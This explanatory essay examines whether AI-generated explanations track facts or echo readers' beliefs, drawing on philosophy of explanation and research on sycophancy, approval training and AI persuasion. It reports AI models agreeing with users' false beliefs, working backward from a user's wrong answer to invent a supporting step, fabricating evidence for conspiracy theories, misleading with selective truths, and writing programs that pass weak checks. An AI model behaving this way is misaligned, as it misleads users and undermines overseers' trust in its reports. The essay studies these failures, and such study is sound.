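# Do Persuasive AI Explanations Describe the World or Reflect What Their Readers Expect?

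## What separates an explanation of the world from a reflection of its reader?

A generative system is a model, usually a language model, that produces new text or other content after training on very large collections of it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how a base language model learns from these collections by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers usually then add approval training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated higher.

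Many people ask AI systems to explain why something is so or what lies behind a set of observations. A gardener might ask why the leaves of a tomato plant have turned yellow. The gardener already has some idea of the answer. A reader's prior is how probable they thought a claim was before seeing the explanation. Suppose the reply says that overwatering is the cause, describes how waterlogged roots run short of oxygen, and convinces the gardener. It may be convincing because it fits the plant's condition, because the gardener already suspected overwatering, or both.

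Training a model to predict text or to earn high ratings from people doesn't settle whether its explanations describe the world or reflect their readers. Prediction favours text that resembles other text, and ratings favour text that people approve of, so facts influence the model only through what people have written and what raters notice. Raters can miss a lot. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on the confident errors of language models, cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to patients' questions over physicians' answers for quality and empathy. The study did not assess accuracy separately.

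An explanation describes the world if its content varies with the facts and reflects its reader if its content varies with the reader, and it can do both. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) measures the reader's influence with a rate λ, which ranges from 0, where the model's responses are always honest, to 1, where they are always sycophantic. In an honest response, the model reports its own signal about the answer. In a sycophantic response (one that agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy), it reports the user's stated view, whatever its own signal was.

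This model covers only short answers. It lets the final answer shift toward what the reader expects, whereas an explanation can shift throughout. It also doesn't represent the facts, because the signal stands for what the AI believes, which may be wrong. An AI with λ = 0 can therefore be entirely honest and still give every reader the same popular misconception.

### Two kinds of reflection

An explanation may repeat what its particular reader believes. When the gardener mentions overwatering, the AI blames overwatering and explains its effect on roots and oxygen. If a neighbour with an identical plant had mentioned a lack of nitrogen, it would have blamed that instead. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how this misleads even a careful reader: the system picks examples that fit the reader's hypothesis, and the reader treats them as independent evidence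 and becomes more confident in whatever they believed at the start.

An explanation may instead repeat what readers in general believe, because that belief is common in the training text. If most gardening pages blame yellow leaves on watering, every reader will get watering as the explanation, regardless of what they suspect or what is actually wrong with the soil.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) gives some reason to expect this. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied those frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors followed one consistent false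 rule, no model of any size up to 86 million parameters favoured the correct solution, which received between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the length of the answers.

The percentages should not be applied to commercial systems, because these are very small models doing school mathematics, and one false rule that was built differently did lose ground to the correct answer. But a popular misconception resembles the consistent rule much more than random error, since many people make the same mistake. Krestnikov connects this to TruthfulQA, a benchmark on which models repeat falsehoods common among humans.

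A check for one kind of reflection can miss the other. Replacing the gardener with the neighbour as the reader reveals a personal echo, because the explanation changes, but it doesn't reveal a popular misconception that is repeated to both.

### How far should a convincing explanation move belief?

Either kind of reflection weakens what a reader may conclude from the fact that an explanation was convincing. The likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is how often an explanation convinces when it is true, divided by how often it convinces when it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

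odds after = odds before × (rate of convincing when true ÷ rate of convincing when false)

Suppose a reader sees explanations for 100 claims, each with a prior of 20%, and 20 of the claims are true. The reader finds the explanations convincing for 80% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, and so accepts 16 true claims and 48 false ones. Since only 16 of those 64 claims are true, an explanation that felt decisive should raise belief from 20% to just 25%. If the explanations convince for only 20% of the false claims, the reader accepts 16 true claims and 16 false ones, and belief should rise to 50%. If the two rates are equal, belief should stay at 20%, whether both are 30% or 95%.

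True and false explanations may persuade at equal rates. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage for the truth when models whose instructions allowed lying argued for or against conspiracy theories.

A more persuasive system can be less informative. In the good case, 80% of true explanations and 20% of false ones convince readers. If a smoother style raises those rates to 95% and 60%, a convinced reader should be about 28% confident in the claim, down from 50%.

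Following the reader also weakens the model's agreement as evidence. Suppose the reader suggests a claim and accepts it whenever the model agrees, and the model's own signal supports the claim in 80% of true cases and 20% of false ones. Let λ be the probability that the model follows the reader instead of its own signal. When λ is 0, the likelihood ratio is 4. When λ is one half, the model agrees in 90% of true cases and 60% of false ones, and the ratio drops to 1.5. When λ is 1, the model always agrees, so its agreement provides no evidence.

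Readers know that an explanation convinced them, but they can't tell by rereading it how often a false one would have convinced them too.

### Tracking, loveliness and the questioner's interests

Long before language models, philosophers worked on a closely related problem, which is what must be added to a true belief to make it knowledge. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, abridged from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, adds two conditions. The person would not believe the claim if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. He summarizes this as "To know is to have a belief that tracks the truth." Philosophers now call the first condition sensitivity, and Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, trace earlier versions to Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman in the 1970s.

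Nozick uses an odd case to show why he needs both conditions. A man floats in a tank while operators stimulate his brain, and they happen to give him the true belief that this is happening. The belief meets the first condition, because he would not hold it if he were outside the tank. But it fails the second, because the operators could just as easily have given him the opposite belief. Nozick concludes that the man does not know where he is.

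A generated explanation can be true in the way the tank belief is true. If the gardener suspects overwatering and has in fact overwatered, a system that only repeats suspicions will produce a correct explanation. The likelihood ratio can serve as a graded and rather cruder version of tracking that uses frequencies instead of Nozick's nearby possible situations. A high rate of convincing readers when the explanation is true stands in for one of his conditions, and a low rate when it is false stands in for the other. Epistemologists have raised serious objections to tracking as a definition of knowledge, and some prefer other conditions. That dispute matters less here, because tracking can be useful to test for even if it isn't what knowledge consists in.

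Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, distinguishes two meanings of "best": the likeliest explanation is the most probable one, while the loveliest is the one that would, if correct, provide the most understanding. For example, the explanation that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormative power" is very likely correct but not at all lovely. Lipton's candidates for the qualities that make an explanation lovely include scope, precision, an account of the mechanism, unification and simplicity. His central claim is that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness.

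That is a claim about how scientists judge. *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism* (Elliott, 2021) quotes a later, bolder claim from Lipton, that the explanation that would give the deepest understanding is the one most likely to be true. Lipton himself asked in 2000 why we should suppose that "ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds". But he thought this worry might be an overreaction, because David Hume's sceptical argument would make the success of any other method of induction equally mysterious.

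His best example shows that an explanation's loveliness is worth something only if it depends on the facts. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis was looking for the cause of childbed fever in a hospital with two maternity wards. Almost all the cases came from one of them. "Epidemic influences" over the whole district would have explained the fever, but not the difference between the wards. Infection from medical students' hands explained both, because the students came straight from autopsies and examined women only in that ward. When Semmelweis had them disinfect their hands, the infection hypothesis also explained why women caught the fever before the change and not after. If both wards had suffered equally, that hypothesis would have lost its main support, but epidemic influences would have seemed as good an explanation as before.

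Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, gives the audience a much larger part. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and so as "a three-term relation, between theory, fact, and context". "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate it instead of handing it back, or why he chose the apple over some other fruit. "Because he was hungry" answers only the first. Van Fraassen also borrows Norwood Russell Hanson's example of a road death. A physician gives the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner as tall shrubbery at the turning.

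So the same facts can properly yield four explanations for four readers, and anyone trying to detect explanations that merely reflect their readers has to allow for that. But on this account, context only selects among factors that science already counts as relevant. An explanation may mention the shrubbery to the planner and the driver to the barrister, but the shrubbery has to exist no matter who asks.

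Whether van Fraassen can defend this position is disputed. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, objected that he puts no constraint on what counts as relevant, so the positions of the stars could "explain" the hour of a person's death. They argued that if he adds constraints strong enough to rule this out, he must admit that theories have some objective virtue beyond fitting the observations, which he denies. One reply is that current science rules out astral influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* calls this plausible as far as it goes, but notes that it makes a scientific explanation little more than whatever science currently approves.

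According to the encyclopedia, both camps can also accept that the choice of what to explain depends on the audience's interests. They disagree about whether, once the question is fully stated, the same account can explain it for one audience but not for another. Even van Fraassen's rules require the answer to be true.

Lipton and van Fraassen disagree about what a theory's explanatory success is evidence for. Van Fraassen holds that it adds nothing to the evidence that the theory describes the phenomena well. His caution seems the better starting point for AI-generated explanations. The hypotheses in Lipton's examples had to fit observations, such as the number of cases in two wards, but a language model can write a paragraph with mechanism, unity and simplicity without any such observations to support it.

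### When fitting the reader is no fault

Readers are often right, so an explanation that agrees with a knowledgeable gardener will usually be correct, and agreement alone doesn't prove that it only reflects its reader. Counting correct answers also won't separate a system that examined the evidence from one that repeated the reader's guess. Suppose the gardener's first guess about sick plants is right nine times in ten. A system that only repeats the guess will also be right nine times in ten. But it is just as likely to agree when the guess is wrong as when it is right, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a gardener who was 90% sure before hearing the explanation should still be 90% sure afterwards.

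What readers tell a system can also be evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) counts it as a fault when a model moves toward the user's belief more than that belief's value as evidence justifies. A model should accept a reliable correction and reject a plainly false claim. In cases between these, how much weight a user's confidence or claimed expertise deserves depends on the system's intended role and the stakes. The explanation should change if the gardener reports that the soil has been dry for weeks, because that is a fact about the plant, but not if he only says that he has never believed in fertiliser.

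An explanation's wording and level can suit the reader without changing the facts it describes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an explanation of how the sun bends starlight that uses the equations of general relativity may enlighten a physicist and mean nothing to a layperson. The light bends the same way for both of them. Tone can vary too. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, the model shifts toward it, and the shift compromises accuracy, independent reasoning or proper correction. A reply that acknowledges the gardener's disappointment and still names the right cause meets only the first two.

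OpenAI makes a similar distinction in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (2026), under the version of 29 October 2026 the model should adapt the style of its answers to each user. Users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one merely because it thinks they would like to hear it. OpenAI adds that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

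An explanation may adapt its wording and level to the reader, but not its factual claims. It is harder to say whether it may also adapt its emphasis. The barrister and the planner can each receive a true cause that suits their question, but a system that always picks the true cause the reader would most like to hear can mislead without saying anything false. Researchers call this selective use of the truth paltering.

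### Two tests

If the problem is one of dependence, the natural thing to do is to change one side and hold the other still. The reader-change test keeps the facts fixed, changes who is asking or what they believe, and checks whether the claims change. The fact-change test keeps the reader fixed, changes or removes the facts, and checks whether the explanation changes or loses force. In simple cases the outcomes look like this:

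| What the claims depend on | When only the reader changes | When only the facts change |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Claims stay | Claims change |
| This reader's beliefs | Claims change | Claims stay |
| Beliefs common among readers | Claims stay | Claims stay |
| The facts and this reader's beliefs | Claims change | Claims change |

A popular misconception passes the reader-change test because every reader gets the same wrong account, so exposing it requires changing the facts. The reader-change test can catch a system that responds to new evidence but slants its answers toward its user, which changing the facts alone may not expose. Both tests can miss an evaluation simulator, a model that answers with what its evaluator would judge true rather than what it believes, because its claims change with every fact the evaluator can see.

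## Why would a generative system tell readers what they already expect?

A generative system can come to tell readers what they expect without anyone intending it. Developers train it partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate an explanation by whether it makes them feel they understand. Psychologists have found that several things besides the quality of an explanation produce that feeling, so training on these ratings can reward poor explanations.

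### What makes an explanation satisfying

People often overestimate their understanding before anyone has explained anything to them. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding and rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta), so general overconfidence can't account for all of the illusion.

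These participants discovered the gap because the experiment made them write. Someone who reads a finished explanation from an AI doesn't get that chance to notice it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that trust in a source can make a shallow explanation seem deep.

Material that explains nothing can also make an explanation more appealing. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested this with irrelevant brain science in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. Participants rated explanations of psychological findings that either gave a mechanism or merely restated the finding. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone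 else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions added the irrelevant detail that brain scans pointed to frontal lobe circuitry.

The irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students on a neuroscience course, but not among 48 experts, according to a summary in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024). The experts found good explanations less satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience than without it.

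The effect seems real but modest. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants that found a mild effect among laypeople. In their own classroom data, from 887 students between 2008 and 2022, students instead rated the good explanation of the curse of knowledge lower with the neuroscience (0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2) than without it (0.83). Their rating of the bad explanation hardly differed (0.07 with it and −0.04 without). But that was a single item, and the results varied a lot between year groups. In their online study of 430 participants and 18 findings, the neuroscience helped mostly with less expert readers, as in the original study.

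Jargon has a similar appeal, and there is better evidence about when and why. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. One of their questions was why some candy gives off light when people crush it. The circular explanation amounted to saying that crushing candy can produce light. The jargon versions brought in colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves, without describing how crushing sets any of this off. Three of the experiments compared explanations of different completeness:

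| Explanation | Satisfaction without jargon | Change when jargon is added | Change when jargon replaces plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | No clear change | −0.31 |
| Complete | 4.40 | No clear change | −0.39 |

So jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical term fills it. In later experiments, participants did report fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon. Even invented words such as "dryholysis" had this effect, so it can't have come from understanding the terms. It also doesn't seem to come from the writer sounding like an expert, because jargon made the writer of a complete explanation sound more expert too, without making that explanation more satisfying.

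The effect weakened after participants wrote their own explanations. Their satisfaction with circular explanations fell by 0.42 points when the explanations contained jargon and rose slightly when they didn't. Cruz and Lombrozo don't conclude that readers are irrational, since a reader may reasonably treat an unfamiliar term as a placeholder for something that others in the community understand.

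*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* also cites earlier research finding that people like explanations that are longer, include more causes, or add an empty label for the phenomenon. A language model can supply all of these whether or not it has the right answer.

### Clarity as a reason to stop looking

Readers have expectations about what is true, as well as about how long or technical an explanation should be. Nguyen's *The seductions of clarity* cites research in which people accepted an idea more readily if they had met it before, or merely if it appeared in a more legible font. Familiarity and legibility both increase what psychologists call fluency, the ease with which people process information. An explanation that repeats the reader's own view therefore has an immediate advantage.

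Nguyen, a philosopher, builds a larger argument on this. People can't investigate everything, so they need some signal that they have thought enough about a question. They take confusion as a sign to continue and a sense of clarity as a sign to stop. The signal has to be rough, because making sure they fully understood would take the investigation it lets them skip. Anyone who can produce the feeling of clarity can therefore get readers to stop before they find the flaws, and the false clarity only has to last until then. A manipulator who doesn't care about accuracy can adjust everything else in an explanation to make it feel clearer.

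Nguyen considers it plausible that clarity ends inquiry, but says the hypothesis needs more empirical work. His main examples are conspiracy theories, where someone may intend the effect, and bureaucratic metrics, where often nobody does. He compares the metrics to an excellent pastry shop, which is a hostile environment for someone trying to eat well even though the baker means no harm. He also borrows an evolutionary idea about function. If an institution adopts a metric for accounting but the metric spreads because people find it seductive, then being seductive has become part of its function. This argument extends naturally to approval training. When raters choose the answer that feels clearer, training reproduces whatever made it feel that way, even if nobody intends to manipulate readers.

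The feeling of understanding is arguably useful even though it is fallible. Nguyen reports a Bayesian analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who concluded that fluency is a good guide to truth when a person's environment contains more true claims than false ones, and that it becomes a better guide as the proportion of true claims rises. Experiments on explanations also give this view some support. In Cruz and Lombrozo's figures, a circular explanation with added jargon scores about 3.5, well below the 4.4 for a plain complete one. Väth and colleagues found that participants at every level of expertise rated good explanations above bad ones, although the differences were surprisingly small. Lipton's defence of loveliness as a guide to likeliness depends on the same hope that what satisfies us is connected with what is true.

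The reply is probably right about most human writing. A person who doesn't know how something works will often struggle to explain it completely and coherently, so completeness is some evidence of knowledge. That evidence is weaker when a system can explain a false cause as completely as a true one. The experiments varied how complete the explanations were and how much jargon they used, but not whether they were true, so they don't show that readers can tell a complete true explanation from a complete false one.

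### How a preference becomes a reward

Before anyone rates its answers, a language model has already learned from explanations that people wrote to satisfy other people, so it will tend to repeat those writers' habits along with their facts. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that training data may capture the cues that the public responds to, so models could come to include jargon by default.

Approval training then selects among the kinds of answer the model can already give. Usually, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to answers people prefer. They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

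In a 2023 study of sycophancy, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined human comparisons of responses used to train models. They found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness and other qualities. This established a bias in the data, but not how much of it would remain in the trained model.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics. For an idealized version of the training, the probability of each answer gets multiplied by e^(β × reward) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β stands for how hard the training pushes toward high scores. The simplest case is one where the user has stated a false belief, every answer that agrees with it earns one reward, and every answer that corrects it earns another. With the standard formula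 for turning comparisons into rewards, known as the Bradley-Terry model, the result is:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (share of raters preferring agreement ÷ share preferring correction)^β

Suppose the model initially agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Training with β = 1 raises agreement to 39%, and β = 5 raises it to 76%, so even a slight preference among raters can make the model agree much more often. If raters instead prefer the correcting answer in 60% of comparisons, β = 5 reduces agreement to about 5%. The result also depends on the starting rate. If the model initially agrees only 1% of the time, training with β = 5 on raters who favour agreement raises that to only about 7%.

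Because answers vary in quality, it is harder to predict the effect of training from how often raters prefer agreement. Suppose one correcting answer in ten beats agreeing answers 99% of the time, while agreeing answers win 60% of comparisons with the other nine. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but correction earns a slightly higher average reward because the reward depends on how decisively an answer wins. Gentle training will then make the model less sycophantic. Under strong training, the very highest scores matter more relative to the average, so a few extremely appealing answers can determine whether the model becomes more or less sycophantic.

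Shapira and colleagues then examined publicly available reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own, and generated 128 responses to each, with instructions to endorse the user's mistake in half and correct it in the other half. For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses earned more reward on average. The researchers also generated several responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where agreeing responses earned more reward, and more truthful on the rest. A model that had gone through full approval training was more sycophantic overall than its starting version.

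This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it also limits the complaint, because the reward favoured correction on most of these prompts. Approval training can make the same model more truthful on some questions and more deferential on others, and a single average would hide both changes.

Shapira and colleagues give two possible reasons why a rater would prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief, and these correspond to the two kinds of reflection. The rater may like an answer that supports the user and saves face, even without sharing the user's view. Training on that preference produces a personal echo. Or the rater may share the user's misconception and think the agreeing answer is correct, in which case training teaches the model what raters in general believe. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias will be worst when raters judge answers to their own prompts.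 Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers to their own questions, collects its ratings this way. The conjecture is plausible but still needs to be tested.

Users of finished products appear to share the raters' preference. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports two studies from 2025. In one, users rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use the system again. In the other, users trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. A company that follows its users' ratings will therefore get little warning that its model is sycophantic.

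Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop training from increasing agreement. In the 60 to 40 example above, the penalty would be about 0.41, the whole difference in reward. The correction applies only to prompts where the user's belief is false, so somebody has to identify those prompts. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when an answer agrees through selective framing rather than outright. Even a perfect correction would only return the model to its earlier rate of agreement, and any misconceptions it had absorbed from its training text would remain.

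### Did approval training make wrong answers more convincing?

Sycophancy toward a stated belief is fairly easy to notice if someone looks for it. Worse, approval training might teach a model to argue better for wrong answers in general. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this had happened, and was for a time the most direct evidence of it.

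The researchers had one model answer two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argue for its answers, and had another write programs. Evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions in each task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after approval training. They had three minutes to judge an argument, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

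Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rate of accepting wrong answers is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, so these figures limit how strongly an evaluator's approval can support a claim. In the first row, even if evaluators had accepted every correct answer, the ratio could not have exceeded 2.4 before training and 1.5 afterwards. Approval should therefore raise a 50% belief in a claim to at most 71% before training and 61% after it.

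Wen and colleagues also reported that before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators easily caught. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of the statistics in it.

In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems for one of the experiments, they failed to find evidence for the original claims. Wen and colleagues had checked their implementation by showing that the same training improved correctness when they rewarded correct answers directly, but this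 evidently wasn't enough to rule out the faults.

The critique, published on ICLR Blogposts, states that it does not question the claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. However, the existence of an incentive doesn't establish a measured effect. The figures in the table are best treated as part of the history of the question, but the evidence that approval training can increase agreement with a user's stated mistake doesn't depend on them.

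### Working backward from the reader's answer

We can't tell from ratings and outputs how a model arrives at an answer that pleases its user. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined one case by tracing which internal features influenced which others while the model Claude 3.5 Haiku worked on a problem. The user asked for the cosine of 23,423, multiplied by 5 and rounded down, and mentioned having got 4 by hand.

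The model had no calculator and couldn't work out the cosine. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied this by 5 and got 4. The trace indicated that the model had found the 0.8 by working backward from the user's answer of 4, using the upcoming multiplication by 5. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

The user's expectation shaped the supporting step as well as the final answer, and that step then seemed to confirm the expectation. The arithmetic after the cosine is correct, so a reader who checks only the multiplication and rounding will find no mistake.

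Working backward can be legitimate. Mathematicians do it to find proofs, but each step of the finished proof must hold without relying on the conclusion. Here, the only support for the value 0.8 was the answer the user wanted to check.

The example shows that a model can do this, but not how often it does. The researchers reported that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The trace also doesn't show that approval training caused the behavior. In ordinary text, an answer that appears beside a problem is usually right, so a model could learn to work toward it just from being trained to predict text. One example can't settle whether models' written reasoning generally matches their internal computation.

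### When the reward is a check instead of an opinion

For some tasks, developers can reward a model for correct answers rather than answers people like, because they can check the answer automatically by running a program against tests or passing a proof to a proof checker. The reward then doesn't depend on what the user or a rater expected. If a checker has the right value for the cosine problem, a model that agrees with the user's 4 gets no reward. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward still favours agreement over correctness, the check is badly specified. With human ratings, the same bias can accurately reflect what raters prefer.

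When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under approval training. The comparison comes from the same disputed project, so the size of the difference deserves little weight, but its direction is what one would expect.

A check on the answer may still leave the explanation unchecked. In the reading task, the reward depended only on which option the model chose. Its accuracy improved, but its arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. An unconvincing argument for a right answer is less dangerous than a convincing one for a wrong answer, but the reward would not have stopped the model from giving a false reason for a correct choice.

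The check also has to be thorough. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues imitated hurried human evaluators by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. In one of their examples, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from the model before this training passed 58.3% of the full set and was easier to read, so the evaluator could find the error. A machine checked the model's work throughout training, but it tested so little that it rewarded much the same programs as a hurried person would.

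Many explanations can't be checked automatically. Nguyen observes that we discover a bad theory of bridge-building when the bridges fall down, while errors about morality or complex social events may never produce such an obvious failure. The gardener's question is somewhere between the two. Letting the soil dry out and waiting a few weeks would provide some evidence about the yellow leaves, but a developer can't run that experiment for every answer a model gives during training. It is much easier to ask a rater which explanation sounds better.

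## Do true explanations persuade people more than false ones?

Approval training would be fairly safe if true explanations sounded better than false ones, because raters who picked the better-sounding answer would usually pick the true one. In experiments with AI systems, true explanations have had at most a modest advantage. The size of that advantage depends on whether the system is free to lie and whether readers can check its claims.

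### Arguing both sides of a conspiracy theory

A fair comparison needs readers who haven't made up their minds and an equally capable advocate on each side. Costello and colleagues set up this comparison in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 to talk with a language model that argued either for or against the theory. These participants then rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the model's position was nearly always correct when it argued against a theory.

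In three of the experiments, belief moved by these amounts:

| Model | Participants | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards, free to lie | 1,092 | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to lie | 814 | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 818 | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

When the model was allowed to lie, the truth had no clear advantage. In the first of these experiments, the conspiracy theories were 1.5 points ahead, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 point behind to 4 points ahead. This result is hard to reconcile with an average advantage of several points for the truth.

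The effect on one person could be much larger. A participant who talked with the standard model was 49% confident that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. The model agreed and invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation, in which the model rebutted its own false claims, lowered it to 10%. Corrections also worked well on average, leaving belief in the first experiment 5.8 points below where it had started. However, the researchers had by then told participants that the AI had misled them, which readers outside an experiment seldom find out.

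Participants also rated the model that argued for the conspiracy more highly. In the first experiment, they found its arguments stronger (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84), learned more new information from it and felt it was more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more. Costello and colleagues suggest that some of this happened because people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the model arguing for the conspiracy affirmed their judgement while the other challenged it. A developer who used these ratings for approval training would have rewarded the model for arguing for the false claim.

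In the first experiment, the average shifts in belief were nearly equal, but large shifts towards the truth were more common. Belief moved by 40 points or more in the model's direction for 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory, but for only 7% of those who heard the case for one. If "convinced" means a shift that large, the likelihood ratio is about 2.3. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, and the scale may account for part of it, because belief started at 55 on average, which left more room for a 40-point fall than for a 40-point rise. The true position was also nearly always a denial, so the result could reflect an effect of debunking rather than of truth.

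The experiments produced two more encouraging results. GPT-5.2, a later model, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. When participants wrote mock social media posts, hearing the case against a theory greatly improved their posts, while hearing the case for it made little difference. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately consider likely.

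### Misleading with true statements

When the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, while its power to debunk them barely changed (last row of the table). The share of its pro-conspiracy claims rated clearly false in the fact-check dropped from 22.8% to 5.9%, so the model could identify its false claims fairly well.

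An earlier version of the paper reports that in about 15% of the conversations, the model given the instruction didn't really argue for the theory. Sometimes it began by supporting the theory, laid out accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. Even when the model did keep arguing for the theory, it changed people's beliefs less than the debunking model did.

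So the truth gained an advantage because the model had fewer falsehoods to offer, not because the participants had become better judges. A reader who doesn't know a system's instructions can't tell which row of the table applies.

Belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points, which Costello and colleagues attribute to selective truth. The model could stress suggestive facts, leave out their context, or combine true claims to imply something false. If the gardener's tomato plant is waterlogged, for example, a system might reply that a shortage of nitrogen turns leaves yellow, that tomatoes take a lot of nitrogen from the soil, and that this bed has had no fertiliser since spring. All three statements can be true, but the gardener buys fertiliser and the roots keep rotting. Someone who checked each sentence would find no error, because the fault is that the reply leaves out the wet soil.

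There is good evidence that selective truth moved people, though its exact share of the effect is uncertain. The model made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, and 5.9% of them were false. That is roughly 0.7 per conversation, so a typical conversation still had a fair chance of containing a plain falsehood. But in the earlier version of the paper, even among conversations in the top quarter for accuracy, arguing for the conspiracy raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments. This suggests that a model doesn't need many falsehoods to mislead. However, the experiments didn't assign accuracy at random, and some theories have more true material to draw on than others.

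### Information persuades more than personal detail

Costello and colleagues varied what the model argued for, while Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied how it argued in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them toward an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Across all the settings tested, these conversations raised agreement with that position by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group who had no such conversation.

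Some changes to the models mattered much more than others:

| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Using information about the person | 0.43 points |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 points |
| An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o that differed in its later training | 3.50 points |

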